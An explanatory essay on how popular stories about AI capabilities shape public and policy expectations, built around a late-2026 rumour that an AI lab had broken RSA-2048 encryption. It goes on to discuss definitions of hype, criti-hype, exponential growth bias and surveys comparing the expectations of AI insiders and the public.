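# How popular stories about AI shape what the public and policymakers expect of it

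## What a capability story is: the encryption rumour of November 2026

Few people read the test results of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most learn about AI from news reports, social media, speeches and conversation, where they hear that a chatbot passed a medical examination, that office jobs will vanish within two years, or that progress has hit a wall. Each of these is a capability story, a simple account of what AI can do now or will soon do that people and media repeat. Investors, legislators, employers and students act on such accounts, so it matters how accurate the stories are and whether the inaccurate ones have effects of their own.

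A rumour about encryption from the end of November 2026 is a convenient first case because its stages can be dated and part of the truth came out within a week. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Much of the internet relies on RSA, a method from 1977. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to produce it. RSA-2048, a common version, uses numbers 2,048 binary digits (bits) long, or about 617 decimal digits. Anyone who could factor such numbers quickly could forge digital signatures and read messages that RSA protects.

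### From a link to a headline

In the preceding weeks, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released a series of mathematical results. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, the alarm grew out of vague posts by employees, researchers' claims to have seen the findings, and worried talk among cryptographers.

On the weekend of 28–29 November, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities such as MIT and Stanford. The page announced a statement that the group had not yet published. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the speculation that followed. A post on X claimed that an AI laboratory might have found a way to crack RSA-2048, and Elon Musk replied that he had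 "heard this from a few people". Musk offered no evidence, but his reply gave the claim one of the largest audiences on the platform.

On Monday 30 November Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told Reuters that its cryptographers were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would give no assessment until they had finished. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), which carries the Reuters dispatch, also notes that no laboratory had made the claim and that experts doubted it. The headline over Tangermann's article that day was "German Cybersecurity Agency Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". It presented the agency's promise to check a rumour as a warning, which made the agency appear to support the rumour.

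Better information was already circulating. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy of Anthropic's result, wrote on the same Monday that it was "very significant" and did not concern RSA. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, also reports that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai saw no threat to today's encryption. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic was preparing an announcement on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

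Anthropic's shares meanwhile rose by more than 15%, and the company published its papers that evening. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, credits the rise to investors who believed the rumour. The timing fits, but identifying the cause would take an event study, which tests whether a price moved more on a given day than the wider market would predict. The shares also held their gain on Tuesday morning, when the papers were public and plainly had nothing to do with RSA. Either some buyers were paying for something broader than a broken RSA, or the rumour explains less of the rise than the headlines suggested.

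The mood had turned by Tuesday 1 December. Security specialists complained about the fuss, and Tangermann's article summed up the revelation as a "total nothing burger". But on Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified government systems, told their owners, operators and vendors to accelerate their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

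### What Anthropic published, and what it held back

The papers of 30 November concern lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some questions about it are very hard to answer, such as which grid point is closest to a given position. Cryptographers turned to lattices because the mathematician Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and so break RSA. No one knows a comparably fast quantum method for lattice problems, so the US standards agency NIST based two replacement standards on them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

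An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the company's most prominent result, a new quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), from the anoni.net community, which publishes news on encryption, reports the experts' assessment that the algorithm needs a large-scale quantum computer. Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it would also take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The internet company Cloudflare estimated that it would need billions of logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, while today's machines have around thousands of qubits of any kind.

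The new attack is currently worse than the old ones at breaking any encryption people use. It matters because it exposes a weakness in principle, and CIRG expects others to improve on it. Anthropic also said that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems, but that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which are grids with extra algebraic regularity that keeps the keys short. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the effect on the two standards as slight. NIST (2026) reviewed the papers and said it was still confident in the standards.

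Discoveries unrelated to the lattice papers prompted the government's warning. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company's researchers had been testing unreleased models when they discovered, independently of one another, that certain encryption methods in use across the internet are weaker than people had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, and they leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and promised to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

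Outsiders have guessed at the rest from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to find and remove several methods, some of them common in web browsers. The list covers most elliptic-curve methods with 256-bit keys, which rely on a different hard problem from RSA's. One cryptographer inferred in a post he called "hastily drafted" that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security firm Bitsight read the same list as an inventory that implies no break.

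As Tangermann relates it, the rumour concerned an algorithm that factors in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. Longer keys give little protection against such an algorithm. If the power were three, a 3,072-bit key would take about 3.4 times as long to break as a 2,048-bit key, because 1.5 cubed is about 3.4. In its guidance, the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot upgrade yet, and it would be unlikely to offer that advice if it knew of the rumoured algorithm. This is indirect evidence, and it leaves room for some smaller weakening of RSA, but nothing public shows RSA broken.

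Secrecy kept the speculation alive by leaving the public with little information. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that academic cryptographers said almost nothing about the undisclosed findings, and understands that those who know the details have promised not to reveal them. Many people also treated the lattice papers and the government's warning as the same news. Readers who conclude from this that AI has cracked post-quantum encryption may put off adopting it, when the undisclosed weaknesses are a reason to adopt it sooner.

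### The measured record

Public factoring records show how far AI has come in attacking RSA. Cryptographers have for decades set challenge numbers that anyone may try to factor, and from 2020 until September 2026 the largest one factored had 829 bits. Two engineers then broke that record with the help of AI coding agents. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Weis, the engineer who later shared the CIRG link, factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September, as PostQuantum.com reported that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

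The gap from there to RSA-2048 is much larger than the two numbers suggest. The best public method for factoring numbers of this size is the number field sieve, and the usual estimate of its work for a number N is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula leaves out lower-order terms, so it gives only a rough comparison of the work needed for numbers of different sizes. By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of an 896-bit one, which is why Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of processors. A 2,048-bit number needs about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit number. Better engineering like September's raised the record by 67 bits, but breaking RSA-2048 on ordinary computers would take a new algorithm.

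AI had begun to produce new attacks, but on other targets. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had improved the best-known attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The improvement took 60 hours and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The scheme had previously survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos also broke a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's stored data. Cryptographers study such versions to learn how much security margin the full cipher has.

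The rumour encouraged two beliefs. The belief that AI could find flaws human experts had missed was correct, and evidence for it had been available in July. There was no evidence for the other belief, that RSA-2048 had been broken. Calling the rumour simply true or false therefore misses most of what is interesting about it.

### Expectation, capability, adoption and impact

An expectation is a belief about what AI can do, or will do by some date, that a person is prepared to act on. Stories circulate in public, while expectations must be inferred from what people forecast, buy, plan or vote for. People can repeat a story without forming the matching expectation. Many repeated the claim about RSA-2048 that weekend without changing a password or selling a share.

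Three further terms describe what an expectation is about. Capability is what a system can do when tested, adoption is how much people use it, and impact is what that use changes in jobs, output or safety. Capability stories tend to skip adoption and go straight to impact, as did the claim that no encryption is safe. The lattice attack has no adoption, because no existing machine can run it. For the undisclosed weaknesses, the capability exists inside two companies, which have restricted access to the findings, and by 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking deployed encryption. The earlier migration dates are an impact of the discoveries. If the rumour did move Anthropic's share price, that was an effect of the story and would have happened even if no model had found anything.

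Researchers measure capability in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score different models. It makes models easy to compare, but it stops being informative once the best ones answer nearly everything, and the answers may have been in a model's training data. A time horizon measures capability by the length of task a model can do. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and it is a poor guide to performance on jobs whose goals are vague or hard to grade.

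The third measure is solved problems, which are the hardest to dispute. A factored number is an extreme case, since anyone can check it by multiplying two primes. But solved problems show a model's best results and usually not how often it failed.

Measured progress is a change in capability shown by tests, solved problems or completed tasks, with the date and the model named. Unlike the record of 19 September, the rumour of 28 November had no model, date or result. The joint statement of 5 December falls in between. It is testimony from two competing companies, and the US government took it seriously enough to act on, but outsiders cannot check it.

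Morris's VET framework (2026) sorts common stories about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and the rumour produced an example of each within a week. Hype, which makes claims beyond the evidence, appeared as the idea that one company held the key to the whole internet. Doom was the fear that no encryption was safe. Denial came on 1 December, with the verdict that there was nothing to see. Most expert comment took the normalcy view, which treats AI as one more technology for existing institutions to absorb. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that specialists saw no evidence on 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. They judged the public evidence correctly, but two days later the companies confirmed weaknesses in cryptography that people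 were using, so even the calm account was slightly out of date.

People disagree about whether popular stories usually overstate or understate what AI can do. Critics of hype say the stories oversell AI, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci draws attention to who profits when they do. Others think the stories are out of date, so the public and officials are still reacting to the systems of a year or two ago. One view in economics is that stories spread from person to person somewhat like infections, and change spending and hiring whether or not they are true. Some people who study past technology booms argue that the investment eventually benefits society, even when the stories that attracted it were wrong.

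## The view that AI is oversold

Most critics who call AI oversold accept that it can do some things, but they object that claims about it go beyond the evidence, and they ask who gains from those claims. They make four independent arguments. First, the people who tell stories about AI are often selling it. Second, words such as "reasons" and "understands" suggest more than experiments have established. Third, a high test score does not mean a system is useful at work. Fourth, frightening stories promote AI just as hopeful ones do.

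### What counts as hype

People mostly use "hype" as an insult, but *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives it a definition that readers can check. The paper counts as AI hype any description of a system, or claim about its performance or capabilities, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. A claim has theoretical support if it follows provably from mathematics or statistics. It has empirical support if the research is sound enough to reproduce, the result holds beyond the original experiment, and the wording matches what the researchers measured. For instance, a team that honestly reports a high score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, still produces hype if it announces that its model understands language.

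Under this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence behind it when someone makes it. The rumour that AI had broken RSA-2048 was hype because nobody offered evidence, and it would have been hype even if someone had broken RSA a month later. A claim that was once hype may also stop being hype when someone repeats it with better evidence. In 2024 Thais classed talk of language models' reasoning abilities as hype, partly because the models did far worse than people on tests of abstraction and planning. She also did not expect safe and reliable self-driving cars soon. One of Anthropic's models has since improved on the experts' best attack on HAWK, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Elon Musk's 2015 statement that self-driving was almost "a solved problem" was still hype, since nothing he could show at the time supported it.

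The definition helps less when a prediction names no measurement. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a clip in which Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of the next. He set a firm deadline but did not say what "smarter" means. Models already beat every human at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so both Musk and a critic could claim to be right when the date arrives.

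### The storytellers have something to sell

Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Thais argues that investors who want quick returns reward developers for exaggerating how fast and how original their work is, and for saying little about its reliability. Some developers have gone further, as when the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and Amazon misrepresented how police could use its facial recognition software. Customers and regulators then have to check developers' claims themselves, often without access to the system.

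In *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, Hong (2026) argues that venture capital creates pressure to exaggerate. Funds rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so they push start-ups to project extreme growth. Predictions have the most influence when first made, and few people check them later. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that machines would completely outperform radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

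A seller's claim can be true. Weis's factoring record, for example, is correct, though it was also good publicity for his employer. The commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and it matters most when outsiders cannot check it, as with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed without details.

### How ChatGPT was promoted

Sellers also need people to repeat their stories, and a small field called hype studies examines how that happens. It grew out of a 2024 conference on the social study of science and technology. Two of its founders, the political scientist Jascha Bareis and the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, told Hendrix that they study who has the standing to raise expectations (people they call "hypers"), how those expectations spread among investors, newsrooms, governments and the public, and who profits along the way. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist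 who works with them, prefers to treat hype as a tool of the powerful, because she wants to know whom to hold accountable for the harm.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, applied the approach to chatbots. He looked for recurring metaphors and plots in six companies' web pages presenting their chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles, and found four. All the material dated from between November 2022 and August 2024.

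OpenAI told the first story about ChatGPT, presenting it as a source of knowledge with a landing page that invited users to "Ask me anything!" At that stage the program could not look anything up. It generated likely sequences of words from patterns in its training text, and it often got facts wrong. The second story was about an uncanny machine, and it peaked when the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The third was about a battle between technology giants, and the fourth was about a choice between salvation and apocalypse. The last peaked in 2023, when technology figures and AI researchers signed one open letter asking for a six-month pause, which none of the companies took, and another comparing AI's dangers to nuclear war.

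Some of this evidence complicates the claim that the companies selling AI are the ones overselling it. Bareis found that the Times used battle language more than the chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The list of 17 also includes people who don't sell chatbots, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

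The study is better at describing the promotion than at showing what it achieved. Bareis did not measure what readers believed, and he had no comparison group of technologies that companies promoted in the same way without success. His article does mention one useful comparison. Meta, then much better known than OpenAI, released its BlenderBot chatbot in August 2022, and it flopped. ChatGPT came out that November and had 100 million users by February. Promotion alone probably does not explain the difference.

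Bareis also defines hype differently from Thais. He starts from Devon Powers, a communication scholar who in 2012 described hype as "a state of anticipation" that spreads through promotion and ends in "a crisis of value". Bareis drops the crisis because, he argues, somebody always profits even as the hype fades. He defines hype as a social process in which people stage and circulate an attractive but exaggerated and implausible promise. His definition is useful for studying a whole episode, whereas Thais's can settle whether a particular sentence is hype. Bareis thinks that questions of truth miss the point because hypers do not care whether what they say is true. But his definition includes the word "implausible", and judging whether a promise is implausible requires looking at what the technology can do.

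### Words that suggest more than was shown

The technical vocabulary of AI can also mislead, though less openly than the suggestion on ChatGPT's landing page, and people who don't intend to deceive use it every day.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have an everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings. It becomes strategic when a speaker gains from having an audience hear one meaning while being able to fall back on another. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

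The word "reasoning" is their clearest example. Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but the paper's title states without qualification that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Developers went on to advertise improved reasoning in technical reports, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. If challenged, a company can say it only meant that models score better after writing more intermediate text, but customers and legislators have probably taken the claim to mean more than that.

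For LaCroix and colleagues, it is enough that the misreading is foreseeable and that journals, investors and newspapers reward exciting words, even if not every researcher intends it. They accept that borrowed terms can be useful. "Reward" passed from psychology into computing and then helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine neurons behave. Problems arise when a term spreads beyond the specialists who know its limits. Public confusion may also be commercially useful, since research cited by LaCroix and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

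Critics have complained for decades that AI is oversold. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field's name a marketing term, which John McCarthy and his co-authors used in a 1950s grant proposal to tie together diverse problems. The name still covers protein modelling, chess programs and automatic transcription, which encourages people to think of them as one technology. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

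Some wording also obscures who is responsible. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects to saying that an AI system "decides", because a company or public authority chose the system, set its purpose and can change it. If a welfare office wrongly refuses a payment, saying "the AI decided" shields the office from blame. This objection applies however capable the systems become.

Rehak's claims about capability have not held up well. He describes the output of language models as variations on a statistical average of their input texts, and regards "general purpose" as a misleading marketing term. Language models do write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, but this sets no obvious limit on what they can write. Anthropic's lattice algorithm, for example, was not an average of existing papers. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, now thinks he listened to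 the wrong people when he nodded along to critics who called AI "a con" and ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete". He also recalls laughing in 2024 when the chatbot could not count the letter r in "strawberry".

Words that play down what AI does can therefore mislead as much as words that exaggerate it. McDermott's advice helps with both problems because it directs attention to what the program does. Philosophers can reasonably ask whether a model that finds a flaw in a cipher is "reasoning", but the flaw is a problem for the cipher's owner either way.

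### A test score is not useful work

Even if everyone described test results precisely, critics would still doubt that the results show much about jobs or the economy. One reason is that a model can score well without having the skill that the test's name suggests. Thais cites research on BERT, an early Google language model, which did well on a test of understanding arguments by exploiting accidental statistical clues in the questions. Conditions also change outside the laboratory, so a tool that predicts disease from scans at one hospital may fail at another.

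*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even a model with the skill for a task may change little for years. Readers often misread the essay as saying that AI is unimpressive or has stalled, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They compare AI to electricity, expect profound effects and reject the label of sceptics, but they argue that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

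*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the World Bank's website, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as the language model, and companies build products on it, such as the AI code editor. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

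ChatGPT gained 100 million users in a few months, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a product and making full use of it. Nearly a year after companies first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a feature that chose the model automatically. Many people, disappointed by GPT-5, moved towards the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since their view did not predict that models would stop improving, and by the same logic a breakthrough should not count against it.

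Narayanan and Kapoor do make some claims about capability. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their argument that adoption will be slow would hold even if those predictions failed, because it depends on how people and institutions behave. They add that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their view of safety.

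The phrase "normal technology" has probably added to the confusion. A reviewer on the legal scholarship site Jotwell praises it as a catchphrase and expects people to misinterpret it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks the original essay is popular because people, including her, would like it to be true. She may be right, but explaining why people like the thesis, like pointing to a seller's motive, doesn't show that it is wrong.

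Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are harder to reconcile with this thesis, because they came from unreleased models and changed migration plans within days. People can act on knowledge of a flaw without adopting the system that found it. The migration to new encryption, however, will take months or years, at the pace of the institutions that carry it out, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

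### Alarm sells too

Calling a product dangerous can help promote it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel explained this in 2021 with the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the promoters' claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's "mind-control ray". Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds supports its sales pitch. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that critical scholars prefer to study the latest hyped technology when older ones are doing harm now.

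Even people who don't sell AI can spread criti-hype. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, analysed a post by Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, headlined "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". Marcus listed cyberattacks in Japan alongside a report that more AI agents were accessing bank accounts. Lawson argues that combining such reports blurs fact and fiction to raise fear.

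Others think alarm about AI serves a political purpose. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting the people building AI decide how governments regulate it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

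Zeynep Tufekci made the fullest version of the argument in a New York Times guest essay, *The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time*, on 5 December 2026. Her main example is the rumour about RSA. She sees the same cycle in the reactions to a badly monitored experiment with AI agents in July and to November outages that turned out to be caused by old software. After each panic, the leading laboratories call for rules to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. Tufekci wants regulation, including liability, audits and access for independent researchers, but thinks the rules the companies propose would mostly hold back their competitors. She argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI were as worried as they say, they could slow down themselves, since they develop the most advanced models.

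She concedes that she cannot prove the companies engineer the panics, but says "they sure do profit from them" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic could have ended the rumour with one post, but it said nothing while its share price rose.

A company's refusal to slow down does not prove that its warnings about AI are insincere. A company that feared its own technology might still refuse to stop alone, because a less careful rival would take its place, and it would ask for a law that binds everyone, as a cynical company also would. Lobbying records do not clearly distinguish the two either. According to Bareis, large technology companies opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk that the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the nuclear war comparison, helped draft. That counts against the idea that the industry welcomes any rule based on fear, but it fits Stoller's view that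 companies want to write the rules themselves.

Anthropic's silence is better evidence, because the company could easily have spoken and calmed people down. But it may have stayed silent because it knew of real weaknesses in current cryptography that it could not yet describe, and a denial about RSA would have invited questions about everything else. It confirmed those weaknesses on the day Tufekci's essay appeared, so the word "fake" in her headline was already too strong, even though the panic had been about the wrong algorithm.

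In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) had argued in September that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. Tufekci and Stoller also want rules that the companies do not write, but they disagree with him about how much of the fear is justified. Knowing who profits from the fear cannot settle that disagreement.

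## The view that popular stories lag behind AI

Other observers think the usual mistake is to expect too little of AI. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

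People who hold this view see "it is all hype" as another popular story about what AI can do. It is short and easy to repeat, and it rarely names a model, a date or a test. They think it does more damage than exaggeration because people who believe it make no plans. For example, someone who accepted the "nothing burger" verdict on the encryption papers on 1 December had a reason to leave old encryption in place one day before the NSA told operators to hurry.

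Exaggeration also does harm. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's forecast gave up a career that is still available. The stronger part of the argument is its explanation of why expectations would lag, which is that people project growth in a straight line, judge AI by weak models, discount what company leaders say, and never see the strongest systems.

### Straight lines and doubling

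Suppose a model can now handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and in four months a newer model handles two-hour tasks. One reader expects the task length to keep growing by an hour every four months, while another expects it to keep doubling.

| Months from now | Adding an hour each time | Doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
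| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 16 | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| 20 | 6 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 7 hours | 64 hours |

The first reader expects that after two years a model will be able to do a day's work, and the second expects it to do more than a week and a half's work. Both forecasts fit the first two measurements, and at eight months they differ by only an hour, which could easily be within the uncertainty of the tests.

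Psychologists have known since the 1970s that most people show exponential growth bias, which the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined as the widespread tendency to treat exponential curves as straight lines when judging them by intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence of this bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, measured the bias in 227 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the news was full of talk about exponential growth because of the pandemic. The students, none of them from mathematical or scientific subjects, read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and guessed the number after 30 days without a calculator. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which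 is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. When growth was slower, at 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000 and the median guesses were 5,000 and 15,000.

Schonger and Sele describe a formula, from the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, that treats a guess as a mixture of the true curve and a straight line:

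guess = α × κ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α) × κ(1 + ρt)

Here κ is the starting number, ρ the growth rate per period, t the number of periods and α the weight on the true curve. An α of 1 gives the correct answer and an α of 0 gives a straight line. In the fast-growth question, the median guess corresponds to an α below 0.01 for students who saw a growth rate and about 0.25 for those who saw a doubling time. Someone with an α of 0.25 would expect 0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 7, or about 21 hours, in the AI example.

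Knowing about the bias did not keep most students from showing it. In the first group, 83% thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but 90% guessed too low themselves. In the second group, the figures were 91% and 67%.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run with Americans in the second half of March 2020, that tested whether the error affects what people want governments to do. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's remarks playing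 down the virus. If they are right, a popular story made the bias worse, but the experiment shows only a correlation between politics and the error.

The other two experiments tried to correct the error. In one, some participants first read a short note saying that cases doubled every three days and that many people forget this. In the other, everyone learned the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead, but some made four intermediate guesses first. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others'. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, and differences this large would arise by chance alone about one time in fifty.

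According to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, political decision makers, too, grossly underestimate exponential growth, and this left many of them unprepared for COVID-19.

Applying these findings to AI requires assuming that its growth will continue, which nobody can guarantee. Participants in the forecasting tasks learned how fast the disease was growing and could assume that the growth would continue. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may be misjudging AI's exponential growth, but accepts that such growth eventually becomes unsustainable and that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. A person who expects seven hours may therefore be forecasting cautiously rather than miscalculating.

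The possibility that trends bend is a weaker defence of the straight-line forecast than it seems. In the example, even if progress stopped after one year, at eight hours, the straight-line forecast for the end of the second year would be too low. If the doubling time instead lengthened from four months to eight after the first year, the model would reach about 23 hours by then. The straight-line forecast is right only if the trend bends early, and Anthropic wrote in its June essay that the rate of improvement was accelerating.

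There is no direct evidence that this bias shapes beliefs about AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* cites the bias as one reason why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. The think tank tested messages on 1,063 respondents, but it compared themes such as jobs and children and did not test how people extrapolate.

### Old models, distrusted sellers and unreleased systems

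People may also have an outdated idea of what AI can do. Someone who tried a free chatbot two years ago and caught it inventing facts remembers it vividly and has little reason to try again. Bregman's laughter over "strawberry" is an example. Regular users can have an outdated impression too, since hardly anyone chose the "thinking" models in the year after companies released them.

The closest survey evidence comes from heavy AI users. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the users who automate the most with Claude think AI will take over more of their work within a year. Using AI might raise expectations, but people who already expect a lot of AI are also more likely to hand it their work.

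Press coverage made the same research sound stronger than it was. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a survey of roughly 9,700 users. According to the article, 33% of them thought AI could handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60% to 90%, and about 4% thought it could do their whole job. So about half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks, which is less than the 50% in the headline.

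Even if many people are judging AI by older models, they do not seem to think poorly of it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for the first edition of its Public Record, and 75% said AI was as good as or better than humans at research. The figure was 44% for service and support, the lowest-rated task.

The same survey gives some indirect support to the idea that people discount what company leaders say. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. The question was about who should decide, not whose forecasts to believe. Discounting a seller's forecast is sensible, for the reasons critics of hype give, but AI companies also know the most about the next models, so ignoring them completely means losing information.

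Some of that information is unavailable anywhere else. The lattice algorithm and the weaknesses in deployed encryption both came from unreleased models. Even a careful person who pays for the best product on sale can be behind what the laboratories have, and cannot tell by how much. Outsiders therefore have to choose between trusting the laboratories, which have a stake in the matter, and relying on older evidence.

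### Anthropic's survey of expectations

The most detailed comparison of insiders and the public is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published on 16 October 2026. US adults and Anthropic staff answered mostly the same questions. Both groups were given eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

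The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

This pattern would appear if the public projected linear growth and the staff projected exponential growth from the same starting point. It would also appear if the public were right and the staff were overestimating progress. The survey results cannot show which explanation is correct, because the questions are about 2030 and no one can check the answers yet.

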